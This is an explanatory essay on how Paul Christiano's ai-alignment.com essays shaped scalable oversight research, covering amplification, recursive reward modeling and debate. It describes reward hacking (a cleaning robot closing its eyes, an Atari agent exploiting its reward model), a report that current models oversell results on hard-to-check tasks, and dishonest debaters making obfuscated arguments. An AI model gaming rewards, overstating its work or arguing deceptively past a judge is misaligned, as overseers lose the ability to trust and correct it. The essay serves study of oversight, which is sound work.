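# The influence of Paul Christiano's ai-alignment.com essays on scalable oversight research

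## The case for aligning AI built with known methods

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard, or too plentiful, for people to check unaided. Several of its main ideas appear in essays on the blog of Paul Christiano, an American researcher. From the mid-2010s, he argued that powerful AI might come from existing machine-learning methods and that safety work should start from those methods. Other laboratories later took up similar ideas, though the essays' influence on them is harder to establish than the resemblance suggests.

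The blog was online by 2015 under the name "AI Control". Christiano described its contents in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems" and credited a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. He was then a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley. He finished in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team. By the time Filan (2021) interviewed him, he had left to found the Alignment Research Center. The blog had moved to ai-alignment.com, the address Robert Wiblin gave when he introduced Christiano on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Its main essays include one on learning from sparse feedback (by June 2016), "Prosaic AI alignment" (19 November 2016), "Clarifying AI alignment" (7 April 2018), and the proposals that grew into iterated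 amplification, a scheme in which each model helps people train the next.

### Alignment, rewards and oversight

In "Clarifying AI alignment," Christiano calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition covers A's motives but not its abilities. If H prefers oranges but A buys apples because it believes H likes them, A has made a mistake but is still aligned. Better information would make A a better assistant but not more aligned. The definition also sets aside what H ought to want.

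Some readers thought this too narrow. An AI that sincerely tries to help could still damage its user's values, for instance with wrong but very persuasive moral arguments, and it could fail to protect the user from manipulation by other AIs. Calling only the motive problem "alignment" seemed to make these other problems less important. Christiano agreed that a definition shouldn't settle priorities and regretted having described the excluded problems as less urgent, but he still wanted a separate word for the motive problem. He also conceded that it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine-learning system, since a system shaped by an objective need not have that objective as its motive. Evolution, for example, optimized humans for reproduction, but few people aim to have as many children as possible.

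Developers can't write a motive into a model directly. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number called a reward for its actions, and training makes high-reward behavior more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody can write a formula for whether an answer is good, so developers collect human judgments and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Its predictions then serve as the reward for training the first model.

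A score is always a stand-in for what people meant, so an AI may be able to earn a high score through a flaw in the scoring, without doing what was intended. This is called reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If the designer rewards heavy bleach use because it goes with good cleaning, the robot can pour bleach down the drain.

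The term "scalable oversight" comes from the same paper, although the abstract has "scalable supervision". The robot's owner might really care about how happy they would be with the office after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and these do not always match the real goal. Amodei and colleagues give the most space to semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions but has to perform well on all of them. It might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of the detailed inspection, and later that checking for dirt predicts that answer. Such an agent would have a reason not to sweep the mess under a rug, because doing so would make visible dirt a worse predictor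 of the true reward. As a first experiment, they suggest giving the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple control task and seeing whether the agent learns nearly as fast as it would with the reward on every episode.

Christiano was one of the paper's six authors. The name came from the paper rather than from his blog, but the blog influenced what the name covered. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that its discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning "draws heavily on an informal essay" from Christiano's site, and its related-work section credits informal writing by Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt as inspiration for parts of the document.

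In the 2016 sense of scalable oversight, the obstacle was the time needed to check the work. The owner of the office could find out the truth by spending an afternoon on it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) already described that problem as narrower than its own. In the later, harder sense of the term, an unaided person cannot tell good work from bad, however long they spend. Christiano had this harder case in mind in November 2016.

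### The argument of "Prosaic AI alignment"

Christiano starts from the possibility that people might build what he calls prosaic AGI (artificial general intelligence), a system that can replicate human behavior without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He puts the chance at more than 10%, which is enough for his argument. His evidence is that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well for thirty years against approaches that required understanding how to think. He also guesses that an hour of alignment work is worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrives within about fifteen years, which is also when prosaic AGI is most likely.

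The obvious objection is that current methods are missing something and AGI will come only after a few real discoveries, so studying today's systems may be wasted effort. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues along these lines that nobody would study the hand-written bots of early-2000s shooting games to learn how a language model computes, and that the gap between a language model and an AGI could be just as wide. Christiano's essay partly answers this objection by arguing that whatever AGI people build will probably use many of the techniques a prosaic one would, so researchers will have to face the difficulties those techniques cause anyway. That seems right about the difficulties, but it is a weaker defense of particular fixes, which might depend on exactly the features that change.

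His second premise is that we wouldn't know how to align such a system. He expected its makers to train it by reinforcement learning, which optimizes whatever a developer can calculate. Christiano imagines an automated company trained to maximize profit, which sells cheaper widgets but also lobbies, extorts and manipulates. Its shareholders benefit as long as they control its hardware and reward signal, but nothing in the training guarantees that they will keep control once the company is much more capable than they are. Agreeing to hold such systems back would help, but anyone who cheated would gain an advantage, and a few cheats might be enough to overtake everyone else.

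One reader replied that a trained system doesn't necessarily want reward. Reward changes the system's habits of thought, so well-chosen rewards might produce a mind that carries out human wishes. Christiano agreed that a trained system need not be seeking reward, but said nobody knew which rewards would produce such a mind.

A larger challenge to this premise came from how developers built the leading systems. They first trained them to predict enormous amounts of human text and only afterwards applied reinforcement learning. In Transformer's 2026 news article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says the first step yields something that "understands human values fairly innately". Christiano had been right that known methods would go a long way but had misjudged which of them would come first. Giving a machine any grasp of human wishes, which was part of the problem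 he described, turned out to be much easier than the essay implies. His definition of alignment, though, concerns whether a system tries to do what people want, which is different from understanding what they want.

The third and least intuitive premise is that building prosaic AGI wouldn't necessarily teach us how to align it. Prosaic AGI by definition involves no deep surprises, so a researcher who waits for it learns only details. Christiano sets an upper bound on the value of those details. Suppose the right approach depends entirely on some unknown fact, such as the system's architecture, and a researcher today assumes the most likely possibility. The work is useful with probability *p*, the chance that the assumption is correct, so knowing the fact in advance multiplies the value of an hour's work by at most 1/*p*. With four equally likely architectures, that is a factor of four. This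 gain would be helpful, but it wouldn't take the field from having no idea how to align AI to having a solution.

Experience since then has at least partly weakened this premise. Jan Leike, who now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, told Transformer that developers can evolve their safeguards "incrementally with our models", and Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment has proved easier than expected because people can fail at it many times and learn from the failures. The calculation leaves out this kind of learning. It assumes that a researcher could list the unknown options beforehand, but few lists included the usefulness of text prediction for conveying human values. The premise still applies to systems well beyond human ability, where failures may be hard to notice or to survive.

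Christiano concludes from these premises that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. If aligning it is easy, researchers should be able to solve the problem soon and move on. If it is hard, they need the time to work on it. If it is impossible, governments and companies need to know, because their only protection would be an agreement not to build prosaic AGI.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on the theory of AI safety for years, disagreed about where to start. They thought it probably infeasible to align a system that nobody understands. When a neural network learns to reason, people don't come to understand reasoning any better, and engineers can't explain why the system does what it does. Someone who first worked out the principles of reasoning could design a system that acts for reasons they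 can follow. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* makes a related complaint about ALBA, an early form of iterated amplification. Analyzing ALBA formally would require a model of humans as reasoners with limited computing power, and no available model was adequate.

Christiano replies in the essay that it is very hard to establish that a problem can't be solved, since the claim covers every possible solution, and that the case for infeasibility was nowhere near rigorous. A serious attempt that failed would at least show why. On a separate set of problems, *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* recalls him thinking that alignment for learning systems is more urgent and the right first step. In 2018, Leike and colleagues, then at DeepMind, argued that even with formal solutions to MIRI's problems, somebody would still have to transfer them to agents that people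 can build.

Neither side refuted the other. The theorists asked what would justify confidence in an aligned system, which is still a fair question. Christiano had the better argument about what to work on first, because theory developed after the systems are built can't help align them.

### How the assumption became ordinary

Others also tied AI safety to existing machine learning in 2016. In June, five months before Christiano's essay, Olah (2016) announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in a Google research blog post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and called it essential to ground safety concerns "in real machine learning research". In the paper, Amodei and colleagues avoided discussing superintelligence, which they thought drew people into imprecise speculation. Christiano's essay added the claim that the same ordinary methods might lead to systems more capable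 than people, and that researchers could work on that case directly.

By 2020 the framing was respectable even at MIRI, which supported Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The paper compared schemes "under the current machine learning paradigm", including iterated amplification and debate, and thanked Christiano for comments. Large language models then made aligning systems built with known methods a product requirement. After ChatGPT, according to *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, every major lab was aligning its models with variants of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on raters' approval and disapproval.

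The meaning of "prosaic" changed as this happened. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* still quotes Christiano's phrases about new ideas and unknown unknowns, but adds that such research is often "relatively concrete and empirical", trying out techniques on existing systems. Many people now use the word only for this empirical work, which probably excludes pure theory about neural networks, though the original meaning included it. Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, contrasts it with "theoretical alignment" and doubts that it will transfer to a superintelligence that has improved itself. In the 2016 sense, that doubt would mean the program had failed, because Christiano wanted methods that keep working as known techniques reach superhuman ability. Halberstadt is referring to current methods and still thinks they are worth improving.

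The essay supplied the vocabulary, and AISafety.info's quotation is direct evidence of this. It also gave a small community a reason to work on learning systems several years before those systems were impressive, and Hubinger's acknowledgement shows at least that Christiano was part of that discussion. But the essay isn't needed to explain why the assumption became widely adopted. Once language models could hold a conversation and write code, they were an obvious thing for anyone worried about AI to study, and companies had customers who wanted them to behave well. Christiano forecast this shift well, but most of today's work on current models would very likely exist under some other name if he had never published.

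### Whether the methods will carry over

The favorable assessments rely on how current models behave. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment, Transformer reported. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, told the same outlet that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, though he had hoped for more effort on them. A forum essay, *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), makes a stronger claim, that ten years ago nobody could convey to a computer what our words mean and what we prefer, and now we can. This is hard to dispute as an opinion about communication, but it doesn't address how anyone would check the work of a system that knows more than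 they do.

Some of the same people have doubts on that question. Leike describes present work as alignment "on easy mode", and Greenblatt expects much to break once models are far beyond human ability. Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, explained the reasoning in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025. He considered current models pretty well aligned, but argued that people can correct a model against a ground truth only when they can read a transcript and see what went wrong, which they can't do once the system is smarter than they are. He thought the field hadn't really met that problem yet. He had become less worried that text prediction alone would produce a misaligned model, and lowered his estimate of a catastrophic problem from 5–10% to 1–5%. He was most concerned about heavy reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because such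 tasks reward the pursuit of resources and influence. He had put that risk at 20–25% in early 2024. Developers had done little of that training so far.

A year later the gap between what models can do and what people can follow had widened. Halberstadt points out that AI aligned only by prosaic methods had proved the Riemann hypothesis "without causing too much harm along the way", and hopes that a descendant of today's models, if people can keep it trustworthy enough, will solve alignment itself. The proof is a good example of capability but an easy case for oversight, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line and nobody has a comparable checker for a proposed solution to alignment. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that current models oversell their results, mostly on difficult, hard-to-check tasks that run for long stretches without supervision.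 It acknowledges that few people use models this way and that such use makes the problem more visible.

Opinions vary a good deal on how much work remains. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, another forum essay, estimates that the field has done 10–20% of the work and gives the properties of language models as a main reason for optimism. No experiment on present systems can settle the question, which is one reason so much of the research tries to imitate the hard case by having weak overseers judge models that know more than they do.

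### What counts as influence

People who work with the same models often arrive at the same idea, so a similarity between an essay and a later paper proves very little about influence. Better evidence is a citation, an acknowledgement, a shared author, or testimony about where the idea came from by someone who did the work. But authors cite some work out of courtesy, and thanks for comments may concern a single paragraph. A shared author shows how an idea could have traveled, though the essay and the paper may both record thinking that several people did together. People who did the work can say directly what influenced it, but they may misremember or give too much credit. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is an unusually clear case because Christiano co-wrote it and a footnote links one discussion to a specific essay.

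## Iterated amplification and DeepMind's recursive reward modeling

Christiano's main proposal for supervising a system more capable than its overseer was to give the overseer help from AI. A person working with many copies of a model might produce better answers than the model alone, and developers could use those answers to train the next model. He explained how the help would work in *Capability amplification*, an essay he published on 2 October 2016 and reposted on the forum LessWrong in 2019.

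### Amplification and distillation

The essay's example is a question-answering system, A, that can't tell whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person with a little time and access to A can do better. The person asks A how to quantify solubility and learns to measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks A about each substance and learns that a liter of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar, so sugar is about six times more soluble.

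In the amplification step, a person and A work together as a system Christiano calls A⁺. A⁺ is better than A but far slower. In the essay, A takes one second to run, while the person can take up to a day.

In the distillation step, developers collect questions along with A⁺'s answers and train a fast model to give the same answers directly. That model replaces A as the person's helper, the person can now handle somewhat harder questions, and the next round begins. In Hubinger's notation, Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M, and developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M). Each round needs to make only a small improvement, since the next round builds on it. The person stays in the loop because no outside score defines a good answer. The goal enters only through how the person chooses subquestions and weighs the replies.

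Christiano gave the safety argument in November 2018 in the comments on the forum post *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018). The process starts with something aligned. If amplification preserves alignment, and distillation preserves it whenever the teacher is sufficiently smarter than the student, every later model should be aligned too. He expected at least one of the two steps to contain almost all the difficulty.

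### What repeated amplification can reach

Repeating the loop is useful only if it doesn't get stuck. To make this precise, Christiano considers a class of policies (rules for turning inputs into outputs) that developers can run efficiently, such as all those a ten-layer neural network can compute. He writes A ⪰ B if people would be at least as happy with policy A as with policy B in any situation likely to arise. A policy C is reachable from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if C is reachable from some policy B that is reachable from A. Ideally, every policy in the class would be reachable from the empty policy ∅, which does nothing.

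An obstruction splits the class into a lower and an upper part, where amplification cannot make any policy in the lower part as good as any policy in the upper part. In Christiano's artificial example, a person's brain encodes a random function of bit strings, and the only way to evaluate it is to read the person a string at one bit per second. If the amplification procedure lasts *N* seconds, no number of rounds will give the function's value on a string of *N* + 1 bits. This is harmless if the function is noise, but if it contains knowledge needed for accurate predictions, a rival system with that knowledge could outcompete the amplified one.

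A commenter, Chris Leong, noticed that reachability may overstate what can be achieved in practice. A worse policy sometimes gives better results when amplified than a good one does, so a chain of policies can exist without anyone knowing how to find it.

The idealized limit comes from unrolling the loop. Amplifying ∅ gives a person working alone, amplifying that gives a person who can consult people working alone, and so on. Under some technical assumptions the sequence settles on a fixed policy, Ω, which Christiano calls "very similar to HCH". HCH is a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH", in which a person answers a question with help from copies of the same person, each of whom can consult further copies, without end. Nobody could run this, since the first five levels of helpers would already take 111,110 people if everyone asked ten subquestions. But the limit has a short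 definition, and the amplification procedure that produced Ω can't do anything that Ω can't.

Christiano's own hard case is writing a textbook on general relativity. Each copy of the person works for one day and has never encountered calculus, so there may be no copy that can understand the theory. The understanding would have to be spread across many copies who can still write correct sentences about it. He had no solution and concluded that the topic was probably not a good one for machine-learning researchers interested in alignment.

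### The 2018 experiments

Two years later, Christiano tried it with machine learning anyway. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), he, Shlegeris and Amodei trained models on five toy problems. Each has a direct solution "which we pretend we don't know", as OpenAI put it in a summary.

In one problem, the model receives a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to give an item's position after many shuffles. The question splits easily into smaller ones. One can find the position after 20 shuffles by asking where the item is after 10, then where an item starting there would be after 10 more.

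A hand-written program replaced the person. It chose the subquestions, passed them to the model and combined the answers. A second model learned to imitate the program, so the team could generate training answers without calling the program every time. The main model then learned to predict those answers. At first its answers were random, so the combined system could handle only questions that needed no help from the model, such as two or three shuffles. Once the model had learned these, the system could solve slightly longer sequences.

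| Task | What the model had to find | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | An item's position after repeated shuffles | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined through other variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label belonging to a connected group of points | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs matching a pattern | 10,000 |

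The models learned all five tasks in modestly more training steps than comparison models trained on the correct answers, and needed about twice as much computation per question. However, the comparison models used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used only the calls in the table.

The interesting result is that training remained stable, even though each model learned from answers it had helped to produce and its mistakes could have compounded. The experiments are much weaker evidence about overseeing advanced AI, because a programmer could write down a correct way to split every question. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". They thought people probably could, mainly because organizations often outperform individuals, and copies of a model would be easier to coordinate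 than employees with conflicting interests. They left a convincing demonstration to future work.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had questioned that assumption in March 2018. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) includes Christiano's replies, so readers can see where the two differed.

Yudkowsky began by arguing that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. If good people each carry out a few steps of an enormous computation, and none of them understands what it computes, their goodness cannot affect the result. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules to produce Chinese sentences he doesn't understand. Christiano agreed that aligned agents could implement something unaligned. But he thought misalignment came from specific optimization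 pressures, and he hoped to build weak agents without those pressures and then combine them without introducing new ones.

The test case was Hessian-free optimization, a mathematical technique for training neural networks. Yudkowsky couldn't see how agents who last one day, and can get as far as algebra in that time, would invent it together unless they were blindly running a smarter program. This is close to Christiano's own problem of the relativity textbook. Christiano replied that they disagreed about how far people can decompose thinking, and that simple experiments should settle it. The toy tasks published that October didn't settle the disagreement, because nobody doubted that such tasks could be decomposed.

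Yudkowsky also asked what would keep the process aimed at the right goal. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that Christiano offered as a model for amplification, can check its improvements against the rules for winning. Amplification has only the person's judgment, so it can't do better than that judgment would reach in the limit. Christiano accepted this and said that people would eventually converge on good enough answers.

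Yudkowsky was most attracted to imitation. A developer who rewards a program for solving Rubik's Cubes can verify that it solves them, but not that it does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to send phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem because it would have only that person's properties. But he argued that exact imitation is harder than outperforming a person, so whoever could build it would already have a dangerous superintelligence. An imitation that merely passes for human would not protect against flaws that humans can't detect.

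Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his plan didn't rely on it. He wanted a smarter overseer with insight into the weaker model's thinking, along with methods for preventing rare but terrible failures. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". He also agreed that a scheme that slowed AI down a millionfold was useless, and thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost hopeless.

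Language models have since made it easier to imitate people roughly, without the superintelligence that Yudkowsky thought exact imitation would require. This makes the plan more practical, but the imitation is still the inexact kind he warned about. His objection therefore still applies to the part of the plan that Christiano had left open, which was how to detect harmful behavior that a human wouldn't notice. Yudkowsky didn't believe the scheme would work, but he remained "excited by Paul's thinking" and recommended funding it.

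### Recursive reward modeling

In November 2018, a month after the amplification experiments, Leike and five colleagues at DeepMind proposed using AI assistance mainly to judge work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* starts with an ordinary reward model, built from the user's unaided judgments. Training on its scores gives the first agent, A₁. The recursive procedure then goes as follows:

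1. Agent Aₖ attempts a task whose results the user can't evaluate alone.
2. The previous agent, Aₖ₋₁, helps the user evaluate them, for example by summarizing data or solving smaller problems.
3. The user's assisted judgments train a reward model.
4. Aₖ trains on the reward model's scores, and can then help the user evaluate Aₖ₊₁.

Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user too long. Helpers can summarize the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose, and each job is easier than writing the book. Reward modeling trains the helpers too. But the user has to cover every aspect that matters. If nobody checks whether the ending makes sense, training gives the author no incentive to write one that does.

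The method assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Computer science offers some support. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick. The assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, because a bare "yes" contains nothing to check. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, since explanations are usually easier to check than to write. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer would still be a problem.

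"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" also describes the recursion with a logical formula. In plain reward modeling, the agent looks for a behavior *x* that the user approves, which corresponds to ∃*x* φ(*x*), "there is an *x* for which φ is true". One level up, the formula becomes ∃*x*∀*y* φ(*x*,*y*), "there is an *x* such that φ is true for every *y*". In the forum thread, Leike explained that one agent proposes a plan *x* and another offers a criticism *y* that points out its largest weakness. φ(*x*,*y*) is true if the user judges that the plan survives the criticism. If that really is the largest weakness, the user needs only one check to know that the plan survives every criticism. Each further level adds another alternation of "there is" and "for every". Christiano called the analogy loose because training doesn't find the best possible move at each step. In practice, the user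 knows only that the plan survived the criticism the second agent found.

Leike's team distinguished recursive reward modeling from training a model to imitate a person's reasoning. To estimate the number of pineapples in Denmark, for example, an expert would ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year and how long shops store them. A model trained by imitation would learn to ask the same subquestions and combine the answers. Recursive reward modeling splits up the evaluation instead. The user judges the outcome, and the agent may reach it by a route no person would have thought of. The team expected imitated reasoning to be easier to interpret and trust, but thought it might not compete economically.

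This choice gives up what Yudkowsky valued in imitation. An agent trained for reward has an incentive to find flaws in the reward model. In the paper's Atari example, an agent trained against a fixed reward model earned increasingly high predicted scores while its real score collapsed. Leike and colleagues called this problem "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". Continued human feedback can correct such exploits when the user notices them.

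### Whether errors accumulate

Both methods pass judgments from one model to the next, so mistakes can travel with them. Leike and colleagues left open whether a helper's small mistakes would lead to larger ones in the agent it helps to train. A simple model shows how much depends on the answer. Let *e*ₖ be the share of bad judgments after round *k*, and suppose each round adds new errors δ and multiplies the inherited ones by *c*:

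*e*ₖ = *c*·*e*ₖ₋₁ + δ

With no initial errors and a δ of 1%, the total never exceeds 2% if each round halves the inherited errors (*c* = 0.5). If each round instead multiplies them by 1.5 (*c* = 1.5), the total reaches about 49% after eight rounds.

Leike's team suggested reducing errors by combining several agents or training agents to look for mistakes. They argued that if the errors stay bounded, one could show that the whole sequence is aligned by an argument like mathematical induction. Nobody had measured *c* or anything like it for realistic tasks, and the toy experiments can't be used to estimate it because their splitting rules were correct by design.

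Wei Dai, a regular contributor to alignment forums, pointed out in the thread that the human at the start may be unreliable too. People's judgment is known to be safe only in a narrow range of situations, and a powerful AI could quickly put them in situations outside that range. Leike called this "an obviously important problem" but said it was beyond the paper's scope.

### Where DeepMind's version came from

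Wei Dai also asked whether DeepMind's agenda was a subset of Christiano's. He linked an earlier post in which, he said, Christiano had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively. *Capability amplification* described nearly the same method as recursive reward modeling two years before the DeepMind paper. Developers amplify an agent, use the result to define a reward function, train a better agent on it and repeat.

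Leike answered that he wasn't entirely sure. While developing the method, his team had understood amplification as something "quite different", the imitation of expert reasoning. They settled on that label after consulting Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller. Christiano replied that recursive reward modeling fitted his framework but that, as he understood it, the team had arrived at it "mostly independently". He thought people would probably have used training schemes like this even if they had never read his work, and pointed out that a successor to AlphaGo had used a similar loop around the same time.

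This is good evidence that DeepMind didn't simply take the recursion from the blog, since Christiano had something to gain by claiming the idea and didn't. But he was reporting his understanding of other people's work, and Leike didn't say whether anyone on the team had read the earlier proposal.

The paper's citations suggest a more limited influence. It calls recursive reward modeling an instance of iterated amplification, but cites the 2018 experiments for this, not the blog. It also cites Christiano's 2017 essay "Directions and desiderata for AI alignment" in a list of works whose problem definitions it builds on. In that essay, Christiano called for methods that are secure, competitive and scalable. The DeepMind paper lists scalable, economical and pragmatic as the properties its solution should have. "Economical" means roughly what Christiano meant by "competitive", that aligned systems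 shouldn't cost more or perform worse than others. The citation and this overlap make some influence on the team's goals plausible, though anyone who wants a safety method to be adopted might choose the same goals.

Direct collaboration probably mattered more. Christiano was the first author of "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" (2017), which trained agents with reward models, and his co-authors included Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of the DeepMind team. The team took its comparison with logical formulas from the 2018 paper on debate, which Christiano co-wrote. The team also listed him first among the people it thanked for detailed feedback, and Leike said his comments had been very helpful. Christiano helped develop the reward models and influenced how the team explained its method, but the recursive step seems to have been largely the team's own.

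Leike later moved to OpenAI, where he continued to argue for recursive reward modeling. DeepMind kept the broader aim, and its 2025 safety approach includes "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. The name is closer to Christiano's vocabulary than "recursive reward modeling" was, but "amplification" was by then a common word in the field, so the name is weak evidence that DeepMind drew directly on his essays.

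## Debate and the experiments on overseeing stronger models

In amplification, a person has to break a hard problem into subquestions. Debate gives much of that work to a second model, which is rewarded for showing what is wrong with the first model's answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three were at OpenAI.

### The game and its central claim

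In debate, two models see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The models choose their own answers, so both may give the same one. After training, users need only the opening answer.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows only one of the many possible lines of argument, leaving out topics like beaches and prices, so it stays short enough for a person to judge.

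Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a model facing a capable opponent does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds for human judges.

Counting prime numbers shows how an opponent can expose a lie that the judge never checks directly. Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The debate goes as follows:

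1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second number.
2. She says there are two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the two.
3. She says there is one in 9–10 and one in 11–12. Bob disputes the first.
4. She says that 9 is prime and 10 is not. Bob disputes 9.

The judge divides 9 by 3, and Alice loses. Until then, the judge only had to check that each pair of counts added up to the previous total. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but at least one part of a false total must also be false, so Bob could always pick a false part. A range of a million numbers would need only about twenty halvings.

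The general result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. The judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Each statement by Alice adds a "there is" to the logical formula from the previous section, and each reply by Bob adds a "for every":

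∃*x*₁∀*x*₂∃*x*₃… *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …)

Here *q* is the question, the *x*'s are the statements and *H* is the judge's verdict. The formula is true exactly when Alice can win whatever Bob says. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the solution takes exponentially long. By a standard theorem, every problem in this class can be written in this form with a polynomial number of turns. So with optimal play, a fast judge who evaluates *H* once can settle any PSPACE problem. The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offered it only as an analogy.

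The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and each committed to a label, one true and one false. They then took turns revealing single pixels to a simple image classifier, which acted as the judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% with six random pixels to 88.9%, and from 48.2% with four to 85.2%. When the program arguing against the true label didn't have to commit to a label of its own, accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The programs searched for good moves with full access to the judge and did no learning, so the experiment shows what near-perfect players can do in a very small game.

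### Debate and amplification

In theory, amplification can reach PSPACE too, but in practice debate leaves the job of finding a weak point to the opposing debater. Suppose a person can compare any two vacation destinations and there are a thousand to choose from. Debate needs only two turns, because Bob just has to name a better place than Alice's. Amplification would need about ten levels of comparisons. Irving explained in a forum comment that a person may find it hard, in amplification, to ask the subquestion that reveals a flaw. Amplification looks less adversarial, since its model learns from examples instead of trying to win, but he said neither he nor Christiano was happy to rely much on that.

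Christiano wrote in 2018 that he and Irving thought debate and amplification would probably both work or both fail. Both methods reduce an argument that is too large to check to a smaller part of it, and assume that an opponent (in debate) or a questioner (in amplification) can find the false step.

### Judges who start out wrong

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that training models to be convincing sounds dangerous. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a model could learn to tell them what they want to hear. Their main answer was that in a debate the opponent gains by exposing any trick, whereas a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning can learn to fool its judges with nobody to object. They also suggested using several judges, training them, or avoiding questions that people judge badly.

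*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct a false belief. In five experiments, 507 people judged claims about scientific and technological developments outside their expertise, and about half began with the wrong general idea. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, the usual comparison, a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. Accuracy did not improve under consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Weighted voting among several judges gave the best result, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%.

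So debate can correct people's mistakes, but 57.6% is a modest score when guessing gives 50%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% could easily be due to chance. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

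### Obfuscated arguments

A more serious objection came from experiments that Christiano helped run. He and Beth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI, had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters evaded questions and changed what their earlier statements meant. The team dealt with the changes in meaning through cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent that was saved earlier in the debate and has no access to what was said afterward.

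In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a further problem, which they had no fix for. A debater can make an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate, even when the honest one knows the conclusion is wrong. Their simplest example asks whether RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long, has prime factors. The honest debater can prove that it does with a test that doesn't find them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but to know which, the honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048, which is impractical. The dishonest debater can also insist that the honest proof has a mistake somewhere.

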